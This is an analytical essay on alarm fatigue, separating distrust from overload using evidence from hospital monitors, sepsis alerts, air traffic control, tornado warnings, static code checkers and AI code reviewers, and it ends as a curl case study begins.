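Hospital staff and researchers use "alarm fatigue" for two different problems. The first is distrust, when a nurse who has found most alarms to be false may expect the next one to be false too. The second is overload, when there are too many alarms for a nurse to answer, even if every one is true. Better precision should eventually cure distrust, but an overloaded nurse needs fewer alarms or more time.

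People can distrust alerts without being overloaded by them. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said of a records system's ineffective alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

Many studies can't separate the effects of alert overload from those of learned distrust. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses who received fewer than 10. The first group may have been overwhelmed, or may have had more chances to learn that the alerts were useless.

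In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinics' software issued 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance did not clearly vary with how many patients or visits a clinician had.

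The 30% figure is close to what overload alone would produce. A typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. Someone who always acted on the same number per visit would accept a 24% smaller share if there were 4.2, and the difference between 24% and 30% is within the study's margin of error. Clinicians who get more reminders may therefore trust them just as much but lack the time to act on them all. The extra reminders may also have been less useful, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no practical way to review more than a million reminders.

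About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a rough proxy for false alarms, and found that acceptance fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. This is weak evidence of distrust, because a clinician who has rejected a reminder for a patient can reasonably reject it again, and clinicians did so 88% of the time. If they rejected every repeat and treated new reminders as before, acceptance would still fall by about 7% for the same increase, which is within the margin of error of the 10% estimate.

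Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it many times. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccinations in patients over 65 had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. The researchers suspect that later in the season more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. If so, the reminder's precision had fallen unannounced and clinicians were right to accept it less often, probably because patients told them they had been vaccinated. Familiarity may still reduce responses to other alerts. The same paper cites a study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

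### Answering alarms as often as they are true

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz ran some of the early experiments, and his 1984 book *Cry Wolf* examined how false alarms affect fear and protective behaviour. In one experiment, people threatened with an electric shock went through three stages of warning and had three minutes to protect themselves. Breznitz had already found that most of those who took protective action did so as soon as the first stage began. People who act that early are relying mostly on their trust in the warning.

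Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered nearly all alarms or nearly none.

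Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, someone who ignores them all makes 25 errors. Someone who matches by answering 25 at random makes 37.5 errors on average, about 19 from answering false alarms and about 19 from missing true ones. In general, if *p* is precision, matching produces an average of 2*p*(1 − *p*) errors per alarm. Ignoring every alarm produces *p*, and answering every alarm produces 1 − *p*, so the better of these two rules produces whichever is smaller.

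| Precision | Errors per 100 alarms with matching | Errors per 100 alarms with the better fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 10 (ignore all) |
| 25% | 37.5 | 25 (ignore all) |
| 50% | 50 | 50 (either rule) |
| 75% | 37.5 | 25 (answer all) |
| 90% | 18 | 10 (answer all) |

When missing a true alarm is worse than answering a false one, answering every alarm can become better than ignoring them all, but matching still can't beat the better of these two fixed rules. Suppose a missed true alarm counts as four points of harm and an answered false alarm as one. At 25% precision, ignoring every alarm causes 100 points of harm per 100 alarms, answering every alarm causes 75, and matching, which here means answering a random 25% of alarms, causes about 94. Matching mixes the two fixed rules, so its expected harm always lies between theirs. People tend to spread their choices in this way even when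 it lowers their total reward, as Ellerby and Tunney note in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*.

Matching the response rate to the alarm's precision offers some protection against an unannounced change. If precision falls from 75% to 25% and nobody notices, someone who still answers every alarm makes 75 errors per 100 alarms, while someone who still answers 75% of them makes 62.5. Answering some alarms also keeps evidence coming in, though answering a small random sample would do that with fewer errors.

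A group's average response rate can match an alarm's precision even if few individuals' rates do. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms for faulty products. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The researchers changed this share by varying the base rate of faults, while keeping the alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate constant. Students practised with feedback and then saw the alarm's true figures.

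On average, students eventually answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all when 70% or 90% were true. But 35 of the 56 students either answered at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%. In the three groups where 50% or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 students ignored nearly every alarm, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly every one. A team that accepts 30% of a checker's reports could likewise consist of a few programmers who accept everything and many who accept nothing. If the checker's precision changed, the team's acceptance rate might jump as individual programmers switched between accepting everything and accepting nothing.

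### When people can check an alarm

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, another 80 students could check whether an alarm was true, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them, and no student ignored nearly all of them. Students made the right decision about 98% of alarms at 10% precision but only 82% at 70% precision, because they were more willing to accept an alarm without checking it when most alarms were true.

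The students seem to have checked too often at 10% precision. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so ignoring an alarm earned 1.6 points on average and checking it earned 2. Checking therefore gained only 0.4 points, and it took time from an arithmetic task in which eight seconds of work earned about 1.1 points at the pace of the first experiment. At 50% precision, checking earned two points more than guessing, so it was clearly worthwhile.

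Making each check take about 14 seconds hardly changed this behaviour, but adding a third task did. Students then ignored most alarms at 10% precision and accepted most of them unchecked at 70%. People therefore seem to check even a poor alarm when they have time, and otherwise rely on its track record. By the same logic, if a code checker's precision fell, programmers might keep checking its reports in a quiet month but dismiss them all just before a deadline.

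### False alarms and missed problems

False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, which is acting on an alarm, while missed problems should reduce reliance, which is assuming that silence means all is well. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects are really separate. Their 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching for failures on a gauge that was hard to read. Some had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and others had one of two alarms that were right on 60% of trials:

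- One never missed a failure but sounded falsely on 32 of 80 trials, for a precision of 56%.
- The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures, for a precision of 100%.

Students whose alarm gave false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students whose alarm missed failures. The false-alarm group also followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even while its own alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

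If so, the students were mistaken, because that alarm's silence was always correct. However, it sounded on 90% of trials, so they may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, not because they distrusted the silence. They also agreed with its silence 92% of the time, about as often as students with the perfect alarm did. In the chemical-plant experiments, people relied on silence when it was dependable, however many false alarms they heard.

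False alarms can even improve people's performance on other tasks. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less and did the flying task better, presumably because they had stopped attending to the alerts. Dixon's students, by contrast, kept checking. Good performance on other work therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are coping with false reports, because they may have stopped reading the reports.

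### Monitor alarms in hospitals

Bedside monitors can have low precision in practice. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm from 77 beds in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for a month and counted more than 2.5 million. Most were silent messages, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes.

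Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

The gap between true and useful alarms was even wider at a US children's hospital. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 40 patients and their nurses for 210 hours. On an ordinary ward, 39% of alarms about a patient's condition were correct, but only 1% needed any action. In intensive care, the figures were 76% and 13%. A nurse who measures precision by the share of alarms worth a visit will therefore rate the monitor much lower than a manufacturer who counts every correct alarm.

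The researchers measured how long nurses took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room. Their statistical model gave these response times:

| Alarms needing no action from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

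These delays fit both the cry-wolf effect and overload, because the study counted useless alarms instead of measuring their share of all alarms. On the ward, where 99% of alarms needed no action, a count of useless alarms is almost a count of all alarms. The sample was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. Nurses may also have judged each patient's monitor separately. If a restless baby has set off 80 useless alarms in two hours, the next alarm from that baby is probably useless too.

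*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues, 2017), a larger study at a children's hospital, found that the average response time was more than ten minutes and that less than 1% of alarms needed action. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists other influences on nurses' response times, including time on shift, the number of patients per nurse and the severity of a patient's condition.

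Responding slowly may make alarms seem less precise than they are. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who arrives several minutes after such an alarm will usually find nothing wrong, whether or not the baby's oxygen level had really dropped. The nurse may then count a true alarm as false and respond even more slowly next time. Some people deliberately disable alarms after bad experiences, according to the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, and so get no further evidence of whether those alarms are accurate.

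The number of alarms had little effect on how quickly staff confirmed urgent ones in three Swedish emergency departments. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms, which came every 30 seconds on average in the two busier departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Confirmation of high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour, while confirmation of low-severity alarms slowed by one second for about every five. As alarms increase, staff seem to maintain their response to those they consider most important. However, confirming an alarm does not necessarily mean examining the patient, so these times aren't comparable with those from the children's hospital.

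### Sepsis alerts as COVID-19 arrived

Wong and colleagues counted sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals and recorded a rare example of a sudden, unannounced change in a deployed system's output. For eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9% or 10% of patients had an alert each day. That share then rose every week for four weeks, to 23%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after complaints from nurses, between three and four weeks after its own first COVID-19 patient.

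Nurses could notice the extra alerts without knowing whether any of them were right. A change in volume is therefore much quicker to notice than a change in precision, but it is a misleading signal. Suppose 10% of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic were true. If the number of true alerts stayed the same while the total rose to 1,363, precision fell to 7%. If the number of true alerts doubled, precision rose to 14%. Nurses would have had a much longer queue in either case. Precision can also collapse while the queue shrinks, as in the first section's example.

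Even correct alerts may have become less useful. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and that response may not suit patients with COVID-19. Hospitals were also short of staff and equipment. The complaints are therefore good evidence of overload, but they don't show that nurses had noticed a fall in precision or lost trust in the model.

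Switching off an imprecise alert can harm patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a model that caught 62% of cases had a precision of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Yet *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alert systems, although other improvements in care may explain part of the difference.

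### Do responses recover when false alarms fall?

There is little direct evidence that people regain trust after an alarm system improves. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before a hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%.

The same result could occur without any change in trust. Suppose pharmacists accept 7 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode. They will now accept 7 of 50, or 14%, although they treat every remaining alert as they did before. To show that trust recovered, researchers would have to compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after the others were removed. The same problem affects any team that filters its queue and then interprets a higher confirmed rate as renewed trust.

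Responses can also improve for reasons unrelated to precision. After intensive care nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share of alarms they handled effectively rose from 39% to 47%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. The study did not test the effect of reducing false alarms.

### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

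Air traffic controllers in the United States showed no clear cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to study 497 alerts that two aircraft were about to come too close. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond to them late.

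Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which may explain why false alerts did so little harm. They were already watching the aircraft on radar and could judge the danger themselves, so the alert was mainly a backup. A nurse in another room has no comparable evidence until they walk to the patient. The alerts' precision, 53%, was also much higher than in the hospital studies, and a missed collision would be catastrophic. In signal detection terms, controllers had high sensitivity of their own and a strong reason to keep a lenient threshold, so the alert's track record should have influenced them less.

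The study covered only five facilities, so it might have missed a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about much worse systems. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false. Controllers received only about one alert a day, so any loss of response would probably come from distrust rather than overload.

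Estimates of precision in air traffic control also depend on the method. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US centres for high-level traffic were nuisance alerts, based partly on whether and when controllers responded. This method may count a true alert as a nuisance if a controller ignored it, which would hide any cry-wolf effect.

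### Tornado warnings

Studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms make people less careful. Forecasters use the "false-alarm ratio", the share of warnings that no tornado follows, which is 100% minus precision. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where this ratio had been higher. After they controlled for other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

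Simmons and Sutter also estimated that a fall in the national false-alarm ratio had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. This is the closest thing to evidence of recovery in the weather research, but they projected it from differences between tornadoes and didn't measure whether people became more responsive.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio in people's counties nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took protective action. People's beliefs about the ratio did not follow the actual figures, and on average they overestimated the accuracy of warnings. Surprisingly, people who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves.

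One study measured what many people say they do, and the other measured deaths, which depend on what a few people in a tornado's path did. A small group that ignores warnings could raise the death toll without changing the survey results much. People might also become less responsive after false alarms without being able to say how common those alarms were. In some of the laboratory experiments, too, participants' behaviour didn't match the trust they reported. Places with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for other reasons that Simmons and Sutter couldn't fully control for.

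Most residents also see too few warnings to estimate a warning system's precision, and they may disagree about which warnings were false. If a tornado passes several kilometres away, one household may see a false alarm and another a narrow escape. By the approximation in the statistics section, even someone who learned whether every warning was correct would need about 29 warnings to notice a fall in precision from 40% to 20%.

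The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes a trade-off in which fewer false alarms come with more missed storms and shorter notice. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and length of notice affected casualties by about the same amount.

Neighbours can react to the same false alarms in opposite ways. Nautilus reports on Carnation, a US town where a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real, while another drove to the evacuation site every time. Waiting to check is sensible for most code warnings, but after a dam failure it may use up the time needed to escape.

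## Deployed code checkers: what developers do when warnings are often wrong

Static analysis tools are code checkers that automatically examine a program's code without running it. They look for patterns that often indicate bugs, such as using memory the program has already released, and warn the programmer about each one.

Companies that make or run code checkers report that developers start to ignore the warnings when more than about a fifth or a third of them seem false. But developers also ignore true warnings that they don't understand or that come at a bad time, so the share of warnings they act on is a poor measure of trust. Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own tools while precision was fairly constant. The main cases where precision changed are upgrades to Coverity's commercial checker, a faulty update at Google, and an AI reviewer at ByteDance whose precision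 tripled in 18 weeks.

### How many false warnings developers tolerate

Developers usually define a checker's "false-positive rate" as the share of its warnings that are false. This is 100% minus precision, not the false-alarm rate from the first section. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) draw on their experience selling Coverity's checker to about 700 customers. They found that a false-positive rate above 30% easily causes problems, because people ignore the tool and true warnings get lost among the false ones. They aimed for less than 20% for established checks. Both numbers are a vendor's rules of thumb, not experimental results.

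Developers may lose patience with a tool that has 70% precision partly because they gain little from its true warnings. If checking a warning always reveals whether it is true, checking at that precision is worthwhile on average when finding a real flaw is worth at least 1.4 times the effort of a check. But many developers place little value on finding flaws. When Coverity's staff showed potential customers a serious memory error and asked what would happen if the program hit it, some shrugged and said, "Oh, it'll crash. We'll get a call." Google had a similar experience in May 2009, when hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a Java checker. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%, according to Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*.

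When asked directly, many developers set an even lower limit. In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 responded. Of those who responded, 90% would tolerate a false-positive rate of 5%, 47% would tolerate 15%, and 24% would tolerate 20%. Christakis and Bird advise designers to keep the rate below 15–20%, although more than half of the respondents would not tolerate even 15%.

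These answers may not predict when developers abandon a tool. Only 9% of respondents had stopped using code checkers, and their three main reasons were a change in team policy, a move to another team or company, and not finding a checker that suited their needs. Developers were also split on which error to avoid, with about 49% preferring fewer false warnings even if the tool missed some real problems, and 51% preferring the opposite. In signal detection terms, they weighted the two errors differently, so no single reporting threshold would suit them all.

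### True warnings that developers call false

Coverity's users often labelled a true warning as false because they didn't understand it. One programmer wrongly insisted that C allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. Bessey and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which people who distrust the tool dismiss its more complicated true warnings, which makes them distrust it more.

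Suppose a checker has a precision of 80%, but its users mislabel a quarter of the true warnings as false. They will confirm only 60% of its warnings. Its false-positive rate will appear to be 40%, well above the level at which people stop paying attention, although it is really 20%. Mistaken labels can also last a long time, because Coverity's system reapplies a label whenever the same warning reappears. For many years, Coverity left out checks for errors in how parallel parts of a program interact, because these errors were easier to find than to explain.

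The order of the warnings matters too. Bessey and colleagues suggest that people write a tool off if its first few reports are false, and guess that three may be enough. If true and false warnings came in random order, about 3% of new users would see three false warnings first at 70% precision, and 13% would at 50%. Their low opinion of the tool would often be reasonable. Someone who thought a new tool equally likely to have 80% or 20% precision should consider the lower figure 64 times as likely after three false warnings. The harm comes from not looking at any more warnings, which is the hot stove effect again.

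Google calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer chooses not to act on it (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015, *Tricorder*). A correct warning therefore counts as false if the developer ignores it, while an incorrect warning does not count as false if the developer makes the suggested change anyway because it makes the code easier to read. The share of warnings not counted as false is thus a kind of confirmed rate, not precision.

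Rewording a warning can reduce effective false positives without changing the check's precision. In 2014, Google introduced a check that flagged calls passing too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the check was wrong, but it was right every time. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and these developers were using others. After the team explained this in the warning message, the complaints stopped.

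### Google's limit on unwelcome warnings

Google's Tricorder platform runs many separate checkers, called analyzers, and shows their warnings during code review, when a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Developers can click "Not useful" on a warning. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with it, and authors can click "Apply fix" to accept an automatic correction. The team calculates

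not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

An analyzer whose rate reaches 10% goes on probation, and its developers must show that they are improving it. Above 25%, the Tricorder team may switch it off immediately. In 2014 the rate for all analyzers together was typically about 5%. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that the 10% limit was at first a somewhat arbitrary choice but suits developers well.

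The not-useful rate counts only warnings that developers click on, even though a warning is an effective false positive if developers take no action on it. Suppose developers see 100 warnings, click "Please fix" on 20 and "Not useful" on two, and click neither on the rest. The not-useful rate is 9%, just within the limit, but 80% of the warnings are effective false positives unless developers fixed some of them without clicking. If annoyed developers stop reading warnings, they also stop clicking "Not useful", and the analyzer may appear to improve. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are an imperfect measure, but found them a good sign of annoyance.

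The clicks also recorded an unannounced drop in one analyzer's quality. The analyzer, which checked documentation in Java code, had started on probation, and its developer had worked to bring its "Not useful" rate below 10%. In week 24 of 2014, an update introduced a bug, and "Not useful" clicks rose sharply. The developer used the clicks and accompanying bug reports to find the cause, and released a fix in week 33.

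This is a rare example of reviewers reacting to a real, unannounced decline. Pooling the clicks probably helped a great deal, because one developer may see too few warnings from a single analyzer to notice a change in its precision. But pooled clicks don't show how individuals changed their acceptance thresholds. Developers may have judged each bad warning on its merits without becoming more suspicious of the next.

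### Upgrades that looked like a step backwards

Coverity's customers sometimes objected when an upgrade found more errors. At one company, version 2.4 of the checker had found about 2,400 errors, and staff had fixed about 1,200 of them. Version 3.6 then reported 3,600 errors. The manager was furious that the upgrade seemed to undo the staff's work and that the old version had missed so many errors.

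This manager was reacting to the number of warnings, not to their precision. Bessey and colleagues explain that managers want a graph of errors that goes down over time, because it shows progress and may earn them a bonus. Some customers never upgraded, and others refused to before a release or an important meeting. Large companies often installed an upgrade at least once and then went back to the old version, losing the chance to learn whether the new warnings were true.

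Customers also complained when an upgrade dropped a few hundred known errors, even if it found many more new ones. There are good reasons to want stable results. Microsoft developers told Christakis and Bird that when a checker gives different results on each run, they struggle to tell whether they have fixed a problem.

Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5% per release, which ruled out some better methods of analysis. With that limit, precision can move by only about five percentage points per release, so developers' past experience remains a fairly good guide. But detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 400 checked reports, by the approximation in the statistics section, and several such falls could add up before anyone noticed.

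### The same checker overnight and during code review

Companies often judge a checker by its fix rate, the share of warnings that lead to a change in the code. *Long Term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, from Amazon, explains that precision is impractical to measure on industrial code because nobody knows whether each warning is correct. A low fix rate may mean that many warnings are false, or that developers can't act on them.

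At Facebook, fix rates also depended heavily on when developers saw the warnings. Engineers first ran a checker called Infer every night on the company's whole Android app, reviewed the results, and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the engineers believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. The engineers then set Infer to comment on new changes during code review, and the fix rate rose to more than 70%, even though the checker's false-positive rate had not changed.

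Facebook's developers said they fixed more warnings during code review because they were already thinking about the code in question. A warning from the nightly run interrupted other work and often concerned code they hadn't written. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they went from almost complete distrust to considerable trust in a tool that was no more precise than before.

The two sets of warnings differed, though. The nightly run covered old code, where the remaining flaws may matter less because testing and everyday use have already exposed the worst ones. Google found a similar difference when it surveyed developers, who considered 74% of the problems that stopped new code from compiling to be real, but only 21% of those in code already in the shared codebase. Facebook's nightly trial was also small.

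Social pressure can raise fix rates too. At Google, reviewers can see whether an author has ignored a warning, and usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment. An author may change harmless code because that is quicker than arguing. Conversely, Facebook's developers fixed only about half of Infer's warnings about concurrency errors, but said they appreciated them because such errors are hard to track down. A change in fix rate is therefore useful evidence about trust only if developers see the same kinds of warning at the same point in their work.

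### AI reviewers at ByteDance

Many companies now use language models to comment on proposed code changes. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at ByteDance. One model looks for violations of a list of rules, and a second filters out comments that seem wrong. On a test set of 1,397 pieces of code, the filter raised precision from 57% to 66% but lowered recall from 46% to 40%. The researchers prioritized precision because they had found that inaccurate comments early on badly damaged users' trust.

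ByteDance tracked precision and developers' responses over 18 weeks, so its figures can help show whether behaviour lagged behind an improvement. Staff checked samples of comments and estimated that precision rose from about 25% to a peak of 75%. The researchers also measured how often developers later changed a line that the system had flagged. For Go code, this rate stayed near 15% for the first ten weeks, even though precision was improving. It then rose to about 20% and reached 26.7% in week 18. When human reviewers flagged code, developers changed it 35% to 46% of the time.

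Developers may not have changed their habits at all, although their behaviour seems to have lagged behind the change in precision. If they always changed 9% of flagged lines for unrelated reasons and also acted on 24% of correct comments, the share of changed lines would rise from 15% at 25% precision to 27% at 75% precision, almost exactly as it did. At 63% precision, the same habits would produce a share of 24%, but the actual share was about 20%. That gap could reflect some delay in trust, or it could come from the mix of comments, because ByteDance was adding rules throughout the first ten weeks.

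The final rise is even weaker evidence of growing trust. From week 14, ByteDance removed poorly performing rules, partly because developers rarely changed the code those rules flagged. As with the hospital that removed irrelevant drug alerts, the average response would rise even if developers treated the remaining comments as before.

Some of the removed rules may have been accurate. One developer disliked a comment that correctly flagged an unnamed number in the code, even though Go's coding standards recommend naming such numbers. In a survey of 137 users, 12% complained about correct but unnecessary comments and 11% about incorrect ones.

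### What other companies count as a useful comment

Companies measure the usefulness of AI comments in such different ways that their figures can't be compared directly. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists recent industrial studies whose measures include whether the code changed afterwards, whether developers used a suggested edit and whether reviewers forwarded a comment to the author. It also gives a resolution rate of about 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, an AI system that checks code against the company's written guidelines.

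Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, says developers now resolve more of the problems reported by its code reviewer, Bugbot. When Bugbot left testing in July 2025, developers resolved 52% of these problems by the time they merged their changes, and the share later rose to 78% (Zhao, *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*). Zhao writes that the unresolved problems at launch were false positives, but Facebook's experience shows that developers can leave most true warnings unfixed.

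Developers rarely explain why they leave an AI reviewer's comment unresolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 open-source projects. Of 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 had received a reply. In the 470 discussions the researchers analysed, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. These discussions may not be typical, since a developer who was too busy to act on a comment would probably not reply.

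In the study, about 71% of comments counted as useful, mostly because a person had marked the discussion as resolved. The strongest predictor of a comment counting as useful was whether it included a suggested edit. Developers may have trusted comments with suggested edits more, but these comments also took less effort to act on. Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier work in which comments more often led to changes when someone had requested the review, which again suggests that timing matters.

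A resolved comment doesn't prove that the problem is gone either. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) tested a rule that treats a problem as solved once the flagged line has changed. In artificial code histories, the rule wrongly marked the problem as solved in 73% of the cases where it remained. The figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, but ByteDance's measure has the same weakness.

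| Company | What counted as a success | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (Go code) | Developers later changed a flagged line | 15%, then 26.7% |
| Cursor | A language model judged that developers had addressed the comment before merging | 52%, then 78% |
| Google (AutoCommenter) | Developers resolved the comment | About 40% |
| Meta | Developers applied an AI-written fix | 10.5% with GPT-4o, 19.7% with a newer system |
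| Uber | Developers addressed the comment | Over 65%, then 67% |
| Beko | Developers accepted and implemented the comment | 73.8% |

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) covers AI fixes at Meta for problems that human reviewers had already pointed out. It reports that switching from GPT-4o to another model nearly doubled the share of fixes that developers applied. Better fixes could explain all of this increase, with no change in trust. In an earlier trial, reviewers who saw the AI's fixes took more than 5% longer, and the slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the fixes only to the code's authors.

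*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at the appliance maker Beko accepted nearly three quarters of the automated comments, but the average time to complete a code change rose from under six hours to more than eight. Uber engineers rated 75% of comments useful, a figure that excludes engineers who gave no rating. A conference summary by AI Engineer (2026) gives a later figure, that 67% of comments were addressed, and notes that Uber's claim of better quality lacks a defined evaluation method.

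Atlassian uses the share of resolved comments to train a filter that decides which AI comments to post, partly to react faster when a new language model makes new kinds of mistakes. This could protect developers from an unannounced fall in precision. But because the filter learns from developers' choices, it may also remove correct comments that they find confusing or inconvenient.

Reviewers may also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% less in comments on specific lines. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The paper attributes the pattern to habituation under a growing workload. Reviewers may instead have learned that the agents' code was usually good, which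 would make approving more of it reasonable, and approval rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations. These reviewers were judging code rather than warnings, so the result is only indirect evidence about how people treat a checker.

### Why there is little evidence of recovery

Companies usually repair or remove noisy checks, so they rarely observe how developers treat a bad checker that later improves. Developers who dislike a tool may also stop using it before it improves. At ByteDance, about 62% of users were still using the AI reviewer in their second week and about 48% after eight weeks. If the most sceptical users stop using a tool, the average response among the remaining users can rise even if nobody's trust has changed.

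Google's experience comes closest to showing that lost trust can recover. FindBugs had lost developers' confidence through effective false positives, and in 2011 Google stopped showing its warnings in code review. In 2014, 35 developers ran the remaining version, 20 of them only once. Tricorder later became popular enough that developers asked for its warnings in more places, and some teams wanted certain analyzers to block faulty changes. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes this as regaining engineers' trust. But Tricorder was a new platform with different checks, suggested fixes and strict limits on false warnings, so its success doesn't show that developers would have trusted an improved FindBugs. Some of Tricorder's users may never have seen FindBugs.

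The faulty documentation analyzer would allow a better test of whether trust recovers slowly. When Google released the fix in week 33, some developers had seen nine weeks of bad warnings, while new employees had seen none. If trust does recover slowly, the first group should have acted on a smaller share of the fixed analyzer's warnings than the new employees did, even for similar code.

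## Case study: curl's vulnerability reports from 2024 to 2026

curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has up to 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices. Anyone who thinks they have found a security flaw in curl can report it, and a team of seven maintainers decides whether the flaw is real.

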